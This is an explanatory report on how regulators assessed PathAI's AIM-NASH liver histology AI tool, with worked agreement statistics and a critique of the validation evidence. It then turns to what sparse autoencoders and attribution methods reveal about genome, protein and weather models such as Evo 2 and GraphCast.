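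Most trials admit patients with an activity score of at least 4 and fibrosis at stage 2 or above. A later biopsy helps to decide whether the drug worked, for instance by showing whether fibrosis fell by at least one stage. A one-point difference in scoring can therefore determine whether a patient enters a trial or whether the treatment counts as a success.

Experts often differ by a point when scoring a biopsy. The European Medicines Agency's *DRAFT Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2024) reports that in one of PathAI's studies, two pathologists who read the same biopsy agreed on the fibrosis stage 61.5% of the time and on lobular inflammation 45.3% of the time. In published research that the agency cites, pathologists who re-read a slide gave it the same inflammation score as before in only 55% of cases.

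Drug companies deal with this by using panels in which two pathologists score each biopsy and a third settles any disagreement. PathAI used such panels as its reference standard. The documents call the panels' verdicts "ground truth," although they are the majority view of a few experts. If the tool were right about a biopsy and the panel wrong, the tool's answer would be counted as an error.

### How AIM-NASH produces a score

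1. A laboratory stains two slices of the biopsy, one to show fat, inflammation and ballooning and the other to show scar tissue, and scans both.
2. A neural network finds flaws in the slide or the scan.
3. Further networks classify each pixel as fat, inflammation, ballooned cell, scar or something else. The pathologist can display the result as a coloured overlay on the image.
4. A graph neural network, a type suited to data about how things connect, converts the layout of these regions into a score for each feature.
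5. A pathologist reviews the scores.

PathAI trained the pixel networks on 116,346 labels that pathologists had placed on slides. The draft opinion reports 76 pathologists. The European Medicines Agency's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)* reports 59 and states that they assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. Six of those trials tested MASH drugs, and the other three concerned hepatitis B and a disease of the bile ducts.

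The scoring networks learned from whole-slide scores by ten pathologists. Because some pathologists might habitually score higher than others, the networks estimated each one's bias and leave these biases out when scoring a new biopsy. This removes the effect of individual habits, but not of any habit that all ten share.

### From the first meeting to a context of use

PathAI first met the FDA about the tool on January 28, 2020. PathAI's letter of intent, *Machine-Learning based Model for NAFLD Activity Score (NAS) and Fibrosis Scores*, proposed the scores as a "surrogate endpoint," a measurement that stands in for a benefit such as longer survival. Over the next two years, the FDA sent three memoranda on whether the application was ready for review. EMA gave advice in 2021, received the full application in June 2023 and sent lists of questions that October and the following January. The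 FDA decided almost six years after the first meeting. Slow reviews are common in the FDA's programme. According to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*, 151 drug development tools were under way at the start of 2026 and 20 had qualified.

Much of the questioning was about the context of use, the exact purpose and conditions for which a tool has been shown to work. In 2023 PathAI asked EMA to accept AIM-NASH as an aid to "the pathologist" for patients at any stage of fibrosis. The agency wanted to know which pathologist, and at what point in a trial. It proposed its own wording in its second list of issues, and PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* shows that the company accepted it unchanged. Under that wording, the tool may be used to help a single central pathologist score biopsies in phase 2 and phase 3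 MASH trials, when patients enrol and when the outcome is measured. The pathologist must check that the sample is usable, look for other findings, and accept or reject each score. The laboratory should scan the slides with one specific scanner, the Aperio AT2.

EMA also asked whether PathAI had kept its test data separate, because the company had used the terms "internal test set" and "held-out test set" interchangeably. PathAI replied that they were different sets. The internal set had 632 cases from one drug trial, the held-out set came from two others, and none of the three trials had supplied training data. Keeping whole trials apart is a good guard against data leakage, since one patient's biopsies are unlikely to end up in both the training and test data.

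The agency was less strict about the pass marks. The summary of its draft opinion says that PathAI set them in advance for both test sets, but the document later says that the company had not documented them before the internal test. The agency accepted this, and PathAI did set the pass marks for the held-out test in advance.

### Weighted kappa and the acceptance rule

Those criteria used weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one. In the version PathAI used, the size of a disagreement is the number of stages between two scores:

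κ = 1 − (average observed disagreement / average disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. PathAI's answers to EMA include a table from its largest study with enough detail to do the calculation. Each column covers the biopsies that the panel had assigned to one fibrosis stage and shows how pathologists using the tool staged them.

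| Assisted stage | Panel: 0 | Panel: 1 | Panel: 2 | Panel: 3 | Panel: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 34 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 59 | 70 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 62 | 177 | 55 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 128 | 444 | 61 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 54 | 242 |
| Total | 12 | 170 | 384 | 559 | 304 |

The two sides agreed on 932 of the 1,429 biopsies, differed by one stage on 465 and by two on 32. That makes 529 stages of disagreement, or 0.37 per biopsy. If someone shuffled the assisted scores among the biopsies, the average disagreement would be 1.07 stages. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.37/1.07, or 0.65, which matches the agency's published figure of 0.653.

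Before PathAI could lock the model, it had to pass a test on the held-out slides. The company measured how well the tool agreed with the consensus of three pathologists, and how well the three agreed with one another. The lower end of the tool's 95% confidence interval could be no more than 0.1 below the pathologists' average:

lower bound − (pathologists' average − 0.10) > 0

For lobular inflammation this gives 0.42 − (0.45 − 0.10) = 0.07, a pass.

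| Feature | Tool with consensus (lower bound) | Pathologists with one another | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.68 (0.62) | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.50 (0.42) | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Ballooning | 0.49 (0.41) | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Fibrosis | 0.70 (0.65) | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Without the allowance of 0.1, the tool would have failed on inflammation by 0.03. PathAI defended the allowance on two grounds. First, statisticians usually describe kappa in bands 0.2 wide, such as "moderate" for 0.4 to 0.6, so 0.1 is half a band. Second, pairs of pathologists differed from one another by about 0.1. For inflammation the pairs differed by only 0.08, so the second argument doesn't fully support the allowance where it mattered most, though the tool would also have passed with an allowance of 0.08.

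The rule is also easier to meet than it looks, because it compares agreement with a three-person consensus to agreement between two individuals. A consensus smooths out individual errors, so almost any competent reader will agree with it more than with one colleague. PathAI's later studies were fairer because they compared both the tool and individual pathologists with a panel.

EMA also noticed that older studies had reported kappas of 0.75 and 0.84 for fibrosis, well above PathAI's. PathAI answered that those studies had used the same formula, and EMA asked for written confirmation from their authors. PathAI corrected its answer in January 2024. The older studies had used a version of kappa that squares each gap and tends to give higher values. That version gives 0.79 for the table above, in line with the older results. Yet EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based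 Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) still repeats the explanation that PathAI had withdrawn a year earlier. The mistake makes the tool look worse than it should, and anyone can find it because EMA published both the opinion and PathAI's correction.

### Scores with and without the pathologist

PathAI first tested the software alone on 607 samples. When it ran the tool five times on the same image, the scores were identical. When a laboratory scanned the same slides on three different days with the same scanner, the scores for each feature matched 93% to 96% of the time. With three scanners at three sites, agreement fell to between 85% and 91%. PathAI had aimed to show statistically that agreement across sites was above 85%, but succeeded only for ballooning. The tool was still far more consistent than pathologists, but its scores depend partly on the scan, which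 is a good reason to name the scanner. PathAI's press release (2025) calls the algorithm "100% repeatable," which is true only when the image stays the same.

The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Six pathologists scored them with the tool and eight without it. PathAI compared the panels' scores with each group's scores and with the tool's own scores from before any pathologist had reviewed them.

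| Kappa with the panel | Pathologist with tool | Pathologist alone | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.636 |

The tool brought clear gains for inflammation and ballooning but almost none for steatosis and fibrosis. Fibrosis probably matters most to patients. A 2015 study by Angulo and colleagues, which EMA cites, found that it was the only biopsy feature linked to long-term outcomes.

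The gain for inflammation is also less secure than it looks. In the earlier study of 607 samples, the tool's kappa was 0.41 and the pathologists' was 0.40. In the main study the tool's was 0.42 while the pathologists' fell to 0.30, so the gap opened because the pathologists did worse. When EMA asked why, PathAI pointed to the larger and more varied set of biopsies, and added that the tool's agreement with the panel on fibrosis had risen between the studies. That does not explain why the pathologists' scores for inflammation fell, but EMA accepted the answer.

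EMA also questioned whether PathAI had chosen the right comparison. In a trial, one pathologist using the tool would replace a panel of three, so the assisted pathologist should do about as well as a panel. In an extra analysis, PathAI combined individual pathologists' scores into a second panel. Assisted pathologists agreed with the first panel slightly less well than the second panel did, but the difference was within the margin of 0.1. In its press release, PathAI describes the tool as being as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. The FDA (2025) says only that assisted pathologists agreed with the experts' consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

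The last column of the table shows that the pathologists' review hardly changed the scores, which raises doubts about the pathologist's role. One reason is that pathologists could reject a score only if they disagreed with the tool by two or more points, and a one-point disagreement left the score unchanged. Rejected slides went to a second pathologist. The reviewers disagreed by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%.

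PathAI's reason for this rule is that if pathologists could overrule every small difference, they would bring back the inconsistency that the tool is meant to remove. But the reviewers had less control than a requirement to accept or reject each score suggests. EMA left it to each trial's protocol to specify what happens after a rejection, and advised drug companies to check whether their results change when they use the tool's scores for the rejected slides.

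The overlays are the closest thing in AIM-NASH to an explanation, since they show the pathologist where the software found each feature. PathAI tested them separately by asking three pathologists whether the coloured areas were right. The overlays passed for every feature except ballooning, where the lower confidence bound was 83%, below the 85% target. The pathologists disagreed about where ballooning was present, and EMA decided that the shortfall mattered little. Even an accurate overlay doesn't show how the graph network turns the coloured areas into a score.

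### Fibrosis at stage 1

Few biopsies in PathAI's studies came from people with mild disease. The company argued that this reflected the patients MASH trials enrol. EMA agreed about follow-up biopsies, but pointed out that the argument was weaker for screening, when a trial has to identify mild cases to exclude them. The agency asked for results at each stage of fibrosis.

The results for each stage showed a weakness that the overall kappa did not show. Of the 170 biopsies that the panel put at stage 1, the assisted readers agreed on 59 (34.7%), while pathologists without the tool agreed on 60.0%. The assisted readers moved 34 of the biopsies down to stage 0 and 77 up to stage 2 or 3, where the patients could qualify for a typical trial. At stage 3, they agreed with the panel more often than unaided pathologists did (79.4% against 66.7%), but they also put more biopsies at that stage that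 the panel had placed at other stages.

EMA considered it debatable whether this was chance or a systematic fault. Chance seems unlikely to explain the stage 1 result by itself, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 18 to 34 percentage points. The tool also missed the 0.1 margin when PathAI tested how well it separated stages 0 and 1 from the rest. But in the earlier study the tool had done slightly better than pathologists at this task, so the fault may depend on which trials supplied the biopsies.

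The total number of eligible patients hardly changes. The panel put 943 biopsies at stage 2 or 3, and the assisted readers put 944 there. But the panel put 140 of those 944 at another stage, and the assisted readers left out 139 that the panel included.

Such errors can affect a trial's result. A patient at stage 1 might enter a trial because the tool reads the biopsy as stage 2. If the tool reads the next biopsy correctly, the patient counts as improved even though the liver hasn't changed. Since a trial assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random, both groups should contain about the same share of these false improvements. They are therefore more likely to hide a real benefit than to create a false one.

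### Effects on trial results

EMA asked PathAI to estimate the effect. The company used paired biopsies, taken before and after treatment in two completed trials, and counted the patients whose fibrosis had improved. The panel found improvement in 21.2% of patients. The assisted readers found it in 24.4%, the same as the average for unaided pathologists. The assisted readers agreed with the panel on 77.7% of patients, compared with 79.2% for the unaided pathologists.

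These averages hide large differences between individual pathologists. In one trial, pathologists who had read at least 30 pairs found improvement in between 18% and 63% of patients. They did not all read biopsies from the same patients, but a company that relies on one pathologist clearly takes a risk, and the tool reduces it.

The analysis provides less evidence about stage 1. Only 31 patients in one trial, and none in the other, started at stage 1. Other pathologists had already chosen the participants, so the data could not include anyone they had turned away who would have qualified using the tool. PathAI also did not know which patients had received the drug, so it could not measure whether using the tool changed the difference found between drug and placebo.

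Five re-scored trials that PathAI submitted provide some evidence on that. The tool scored all five without a pathologist. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the tool's scores showed a statistically significant benefit where the original pathologist's had shown none. In a trial of semaglutide, they showed a clearer relation between dose and response, but a smaller effect at the lower doses. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, activity scores fell by at least two points in 41% of patients on the drug and 19% on placebo according to the tool, and in 56% and 26% according to the central pathologist. The difference between drug and placebo was significant with either set of scores. Re-scoring did not change the conclusions of the other two trials.

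EMA found this reassuring because the changes went in both directions, which gave no sign of systematic bias. But five trials are a small sample, and they tested the tool without a pathologist, whereas EMA qualified it for use with one. The pegbelfermin result shows that the choice of scoring method can decide whether a trial succeeds, and nobody knows which method gave the correct answer there. A company should therefore have to choose its scoring method before it sees any results.

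### What "locked" means

EMA's announcement says that the tool is locked, so nobody can modify or replace the model, but the full opinion allows some changes. PathAI moved from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 during the held-out test, and later made three more updates that it classed as low-risk. The agency agreed with that classification. PathAI may make minor changes if it documents them, but major ones, such as adding a substantial amount of training data, may require a new qualification.

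EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification. Each drug company that uses the tool must report every change to it when applying to sell its drug. This creates a record of which version produced a trial's scores. Many of the agencies in this report lack such a record. The arrangement also discourages improvements to the tool. The obvious way to fix the weakness at stage 1 is to train the model on more biopsies from people with mild disease, but that would probably count as a major change. EMA's last review took 20 months from application to opinion.

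A locked model can also become less accurate without changing, if laboratories alter their stains or trials begin to enrol different patients. PathAI plans to compare the tool with expert panels on new cases, collect extra cases at stages 0 and 1, and report any problems to EMA. The agency supports the plan but regards how to measure such decline as an unsolved scientific problem. It also noted that all the validation data came from the United States, and recommended that PathAI include pathologists from other regions in any future study.

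### The FDA's guidance on credibility

In January 2025, while EMA was still taking public comments on AIM-NASH, the FDA published draft guidance called *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It covers models whose results companies submit as evidence on a drug, but not software that FDA staff use, such as the agency's chatbot Elsa. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind companies or the agency.

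The draft recommends that a company take seven steps: state the question the model will help to answer, define the context of use, assess the risk, plan how to show that the model is credible, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is good enough for that use. If it isn't, the company can gather more evidence, give the model less weight or narrow its use. The FDA expects stronger evidence when the risk is higher, but it does not ask companies to explain every output.

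Risk in this scheme depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A wrong decision here would be serious because AIM-NASH helps determine whether a drug trial succeeded. The tool's influence is harder to judge, because sharing the decision with a pathologist should lower it, but the kappas with and without a pathologist were nearly the same. A careful reviewer would therefore treat the tool as if it made the decision alone.

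### What outsiders can see, and who ran the tests

EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH lists the user manual, the company's submission, both sets of written answers and an overview of public comments as documents for release. The submission, PathAI's *AI-Based Histologic Measurement of NASH (AIM-NASH)* (2023), and the answers are on the agency's website. The FDA must post the executive summaries of such applications, but its announcement of the decision contains no figures on agreement.

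EMA's list does not include the model's weights, the slides or the scores for individual biopsies. A reader can therefore recalculate a kappa from a published table but cannot check the table itself or try the tool on a new biopsy. The regulators relied mainly on documents and test results, which Casper and colleagues would call outside-the-box access. None of the seven questions in EMA's second list is about how the networks arrive at a score.

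The main objection to this evidence is that PathAI produced it. The company designed the studies and recruited the unaided pathologists from a network of more than 400 whom it pays for such work. It chose the panel members partly for their earlier work for PathAI. If pathologists in that network share certain habits, the scores of a tool trained on their work will match theirs more closely than those of outside pathologists. This problem affects the comparison between assisted and unaided readers less, because the shared habits would benefit both groups.

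Drug companies also run trials of their own drugs, and regulators manage the conflict of interest by agreeing the methods in advance and questioning the results. That worked fairly well here. EMA discussed the study design with PathAI in 2021, the slides came from other companies' trials, and the agency obtained the stage 1 figures by asking questions. But the agency could only question numbers that PathAI had calculated, so it audited the company's evidence more than the model.

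A regulator could go further without seeing the weights. It could keep a secret set of slides, recruit its own panel to score them, and have PathAI's software score the same slides under supervision. The set could include as many stage 1 biopsies as the regulator wanted, from more than one country. The regulator could also test each new version on the same slides, which might make updates possible without another review lasting years. It would mainly need to secure pathologists' time and persuade drug companies to provide the slides.

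## What researchers can learn from the inside of a genome model

The European Medicines Agency qualified AIM-NASH without examining its weights. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, gives a good idea of how much more an agency could learn by examining them, because Evo 2's weights are public and outside researchers have studied them since early 2025. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, built Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post from March 2026, describes it as the largest fully open model in biology at the time of its first release.

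Evo 2 reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts the next one. Its larger version has 40 billion weights. According to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, the developers trained it on more than 128,000 genomes, or 9.3 trillion letters. Researchers use it to predict which mutations cause disease, and *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) explores whether it can pick out worrying genes in samples of mixed DNA. A health agency might want to do either. The weights are published, but the model is so complex that nobody can tell from them why it rates one mutation as harmful and another as harmless.

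### How a sparse autoencoder works

When Evo 2 processes a letter of DNA, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In layer 26 of the smaller version, which has 7 billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries. A single entry usually responds to several unrelated things, apparently because networks store more concepts than they have entries. A network can do this by giving each concept, such as the start of a gene, a direction, meaning a particular mixture of entries.

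A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network used to search for those directions. Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked with the Arc Institute, describes how it trained one in its post *Interpreting Evo 2*.

1. Run DNA through Evo 2 and record the activations, x, for each letter.
2. An encoder multiplies x by a table of weights to get 32,768 numbers, one for each "feature".
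3. Set all but the largest of these numbers to zero. The result, f, gives the strengths of the few features that remain active.
4. A decoder holds one direction for each feature. It multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength and adds them up to produce x̂, an imitation of x.
5. Adjust the encoder and decoder to bring x̂ closer to x, and repeat with more DNA.

In symbols, the decoder computes x̂ = Wf + b, where the columns of W are the directions and b is a constant. Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give its usual form:

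loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Ω(f) ]

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the imitation, Ω(f) is a penalty on active features, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Goodfire's version, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features. It processes B letters at once and keeps only the kB largest feature strengths among them. Each letter has k active features on average, but some can have more.

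Suppose the activations for a letter are two numbers, 2 and 2.1, and the autoencoder may use only one feature. A feature with the direction (1, 0) can match the 2 but leaves a squared error of 2.1², or 4.41. A feature with the direction (1, 1) and a strength of 2.05 leaves a squared error of 0.005. If many letters produce two similar numbers, training will favour a feature like (1, 1). That feature may not correspond to anything in biology, because the loss measures only how closely the autoencoder reproduces the activations.

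Researchers also choose the number of features. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* describes another autoencoder for layer 26 of Evo 2, with three penalty terms in its loss. The autoencoder's developers tried 31 configurations, with 2,048 to 32,768 features and limits of 4 to 128 active at a time. They could choose the configuration that worked best for their purpose, but Evo 2 itself does not determine a correct number of features.

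### Matching a feature to known biology

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers compare it with DNA that biologists have already annotated. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to do this. The researchers labelled the letters of human chromosome 14 where regulatory proteins bind, and counted a feature as "on" wherever its strength exceeded 0.15. Precision is the share of the "on" letters that have the label. Recall is the share of the labelled letters where the feature is on. The F1 score combines them:

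F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a gene is 1,000 letters long and a feature is on for 900 letters, 810 of them inside the gene, the feature's precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.81 and its F1 is 0.85.

Goodfire used a more lenient score, which *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) introduced for proteins. It gives a feature credit for a whole region if the feature is active anywhere inside it. This is fair to a feature that picks out a landmark within a region. For example, one *InterPLM* feature is active at just two positions in a type of enzyme region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It was never wrong in the paper's test, but its recall was 0.011 when counted by position, which makes its F1 about 0.02. Counted by region, both are 1. However, a high regional score doesn't show that a feature marks where a gene begins and ends.

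### Features in Evo 2

Goodfire trained autoencoders on several layers and concentrated on layer 26 because its features looked the most interesting to biologists. Some match coding sequences, the parts of DNA that carry instructions for building proteins. Others match the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, several kinds of RNA, or DNA that came from viruses. A few match the shapes of proteins. In one stretch of the *E. coli* genome, the features for spirals and sheets line up with the protein structure predicted by AlphaFold 3, another AI model. This is remarkable for a model trained on DNA alone, though a measured structure would be better evidence than another model's prediction.

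Goodfire's post gives no scores for individual features. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a website that displays features on 100 bacterial genomes, describes many of the F1 scores as very high. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, gives more precise figures for human DNA. Autoencoder features matched the annotations better than the raw activations did in 42 of 55 tests. In 26 of those 42, slightly under half of all the tests, the features also had an F1 above 0.7.

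Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested one feature much more thoroughly in *LAMBDA*. Lindsey and several of the others work at the US National Library of Medicine. The Evo 2 team had linked feature 19746 to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Lindsey and colleagues ran the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 confirmed prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Overall it scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small classifier that they trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best specialised tool scored about 0.79. The feature did well for something that nobody trained to find viruses, but worse than a few well-chosen genomes would suggest.

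### A protein model and a weather model

Researchers have used the same method on other scientific models, including GraphCast, the basis of NOAA's AI forecasts.

| | Evo 2 | ESM-2 | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | DNA | Proteins | Weather |
| Weights in the version studied | 7 billion | 8 million | 36.7 million |
| Activations at each position | 4,096 | 320 | 512 |
| Autoencoder features | 32,768 | 10,240 | 4,096 |

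Simon and Zou compared the features of ESM-2 with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched an annotation with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 of the raw activations. (*From conservation scores to language models*, a later review, gives the number of features as 2,309.) When they shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the whole procedure, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot annotation, although hundreds still matched a single type of amino acid. The Swiss-Prot matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training, while the amino acid matches can come from the data alone.

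MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied GraphCast in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. One feature marks hurricanes and typhoons around the world with an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single activation. Two others track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs.

MacMillan and Ouellette then altered the hurricane feature while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. Raising the feature's strength by 5% or 10% strengthened the predicted storm, and lowering it weakened the storm. The storm kept roughly to its path, faded over land and largely preserved the usual balance between wind and pressure. Only the largest increase, 50%, produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

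An experiment like this goes further than matching because it shows that changing the feature changes the forecast. But it doesn't prove that GraphCast normally forecasts hurricanes this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on a language model in which an edit changed the answer by a route the model had not been using. MacMillan and Ouellette also leave open whether GraphCast's later steps repaired the altered storm into a plausible one.

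Researchers found some features in GraphCast that are active at particular points of its internal mesh, often regardless of the weather there. These features ought to interest NOAA, but nobody knows yet whether they make the forecasts worse.

### Names come from existing knowledge

Researchers name a feature after an annotation it matches, so a feature that matches none stays unnamed. Swiss-Prot annotations covered fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's features. The Evo 2 team instead started from a known concept and searched for a matching feature, as Mukherjee explains in *contrastive feature search*. This is an efficient way to find what biologists already know about, but it can't find anything else. An auditor would probably care more about the unnamed features, since one might reflect a shortcut, such as relying on a quirk in how one laboratory prepares its samples.

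Language models can now describe features that have no names. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe about 1,200 features, then use each description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new proteins. The typical correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that AI agents based on GPT-5 labelled all 16,384 features for a newer protein model.

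Even a full set of feature labels does not fully explain a model, though. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples, and as better supported if it predicts the feature's behaviour on unseen cases, including near misses, and does not fit similar features equally well. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* is suitably cautious in calling its matches candidate associations, since its researchers used the same data to choose the features and to display them.

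The annotations can also be wrong. One of Simon and Zou's features was active on a protein that, according to Swiss-Prot, lacked the expected pattern, but another database confirmed that the protein had it. Someone therefore has to check each of a feature's apparent errors, because some are gaps in the database.

### Activity that no feature explains

An autoencoder never reproduces a model's activations exactly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma 2 reproduced about 85% of the variation in its activations. No feature accounts for the remaining 15%, and we can't assume it is noise. When MacMillan and Ouellette altered the hurricane feature, they had to add the unexplained part back in to keep GraphCast working as intended.

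Some concepts also have no clear feature. MacMillan and Ouellette looked for one that marks atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary weather system can hold a heatwave in place for days. Their best candidate had an F1 of 0.1. GraphCast presumably needs some way of handling blocking to forecast as well as it does, so the model probably contains the information in a form that the autoencoder did not isolate. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an autoencoder may split a concept among several features or merge it into a more specialised one. An auditor who finds no feature for a patient's sex, for example, can't conclude that the model ignores it.

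### Several explanations can fit the same activity

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast. The feature that best followed cyclones had a typical F1 of between 0.35 and 0.51, depending on the run, and its lead over the next-best feature was large in one run and very small in another. In all five, each property of a storm was spread over several features, and a smaller group of these reflected both the storm's position and its pressure pattern. In GraphCast's deeper layers, the leading features matched the storm's position six hours later better than its present position, as one would expect if the model works out its forecast gradually. An auditor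 could report these broader patterns with more confidence than a claim about a single "hurricane feature".

Korznikov and colleagues give a more serious reason for doubt. They trained autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values, or held close to them, so that the autoencoders could not freely learn their own directions or when each feature became active. These restricted versions did about as well as normal autoencoders on standard tests, when they should have done much worse. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how easy their features were to interpret, 0.69 against 0.72 for how precisely features matched concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

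They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, which gave them a correct answer to check against, unlike real data. In the simplest setting, BatchTopK, the design that Goodfire chose for Evo 2, reproduced about 67% of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, a similar design that fixes the number of active features for each input, recovered nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%.

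Artificial data may be a poor guide to DNA. Simon and Zou's test with shuffled weights shows that the biology in the features comes from ESM-2's training. Korznikov and colleagues show that a good score does not prove that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses. These findings are compatible because many different sets of directions may reflect the same information.

### Attribution scores and the impossibility theorem

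Attribution methods are an older and more common kind of explanation. They score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, so a genome model's explanation has a score for every letter of DNA. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of these methods can do no better than random guessing at some tasks. The family includes two of the best-known methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

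The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for some baseline input. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

Suppose a model predicts how fast a bacterium grows from temperature alone. It predicts a rate of 1 at the baseline of 20°C and a rate of 5 at 38°C, so a complete method must give temperature a score of 4. The score is the same whether predicted growth is still rising at 38°C or peaked at 36°C and is now falling, so a user can't tell from it whether one more degree would speed up growth or slow it down.

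Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such failures are possible for any reasonably flexible type of model, including neural networks. They do not prove that the scores are always useless. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the example, the user could ask for a prediction at 39°C. An auditor would learn more from that query than from an explanation in this case, and the query requires only black-box access.

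Genome models have had similar problems in practice. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) applied five explanation methods to three genome models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. Evo 2 was not among them. The average rank correlation between the scores of any two methods was below 0.4. All the methods did fairly well at finding the binding site of one protein, which is long and distinctive. Nearly every explanation missed the binding sites of two other proteins, which bind in regions where particular DNA letters are unusually common.

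A miss does not always mean the explanation is wrong, because the model may really be relying on how common the letters are. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed the letters that each method rated most important. For those two proteins, this hardly changed the predictions of the model they examined most closely, so the methods had apparently failed to find what the model was using. They also used a language model to extract details from 3,575 genomics papers, and found that 86% had used only one explanation method and fewer than 3% had checked an explanation with a laboratory experiment.

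### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if the features captured real concepts, they should help with a practical task. They tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in messages to a chatbot, including messages that used new tricks to get past its safety training. A classifier that used a few autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

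The features helped the researchers find misleading patterns in their data, although the researchers thought they could have found these without an autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match the apparent benefits of sparse autoencoders. The two groups shared some members, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

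Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the test was not really about autoencoders. Even a perfect autoencoder might do worse in such a comparison, because a classifier limited to a few concepts does not necessarily handle new cases better. Marks thinks interpretability is most useful when nobody can collect the data that would separate an unwanted cue from a legitimate one. Marks's example was a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies and partly relies on their gender. Researchers can find the gender features and switch them off without labelling anyone's gender. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well in that case.

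By October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues had enough studies to explain much of the disagreement about autoencoders. The results depend on the task and on how good the competing method is. In steering which language a chatbot used, a simple direction taken from the activations scored 84.5 and an autoencoder feature scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers. An autoencoder's ready-made features can still help researchers explore a model before they know what to look for.

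The work on Evo 2 fits this account. The classifier in *LAMBDA* beat the prophage feature. *evee explaining genetic variants* reports that Goodfire later trained a small classifier directly on Evo 2's activations to predict which mutations cause disease. An agency with a specific question and labelled examples should probably also train a classifier on the model's activations.

### Whether anyone needs an explanation

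Given these limits, some researchers think that agencies should avoid opaque models, and others that they can trust such models without explanations.

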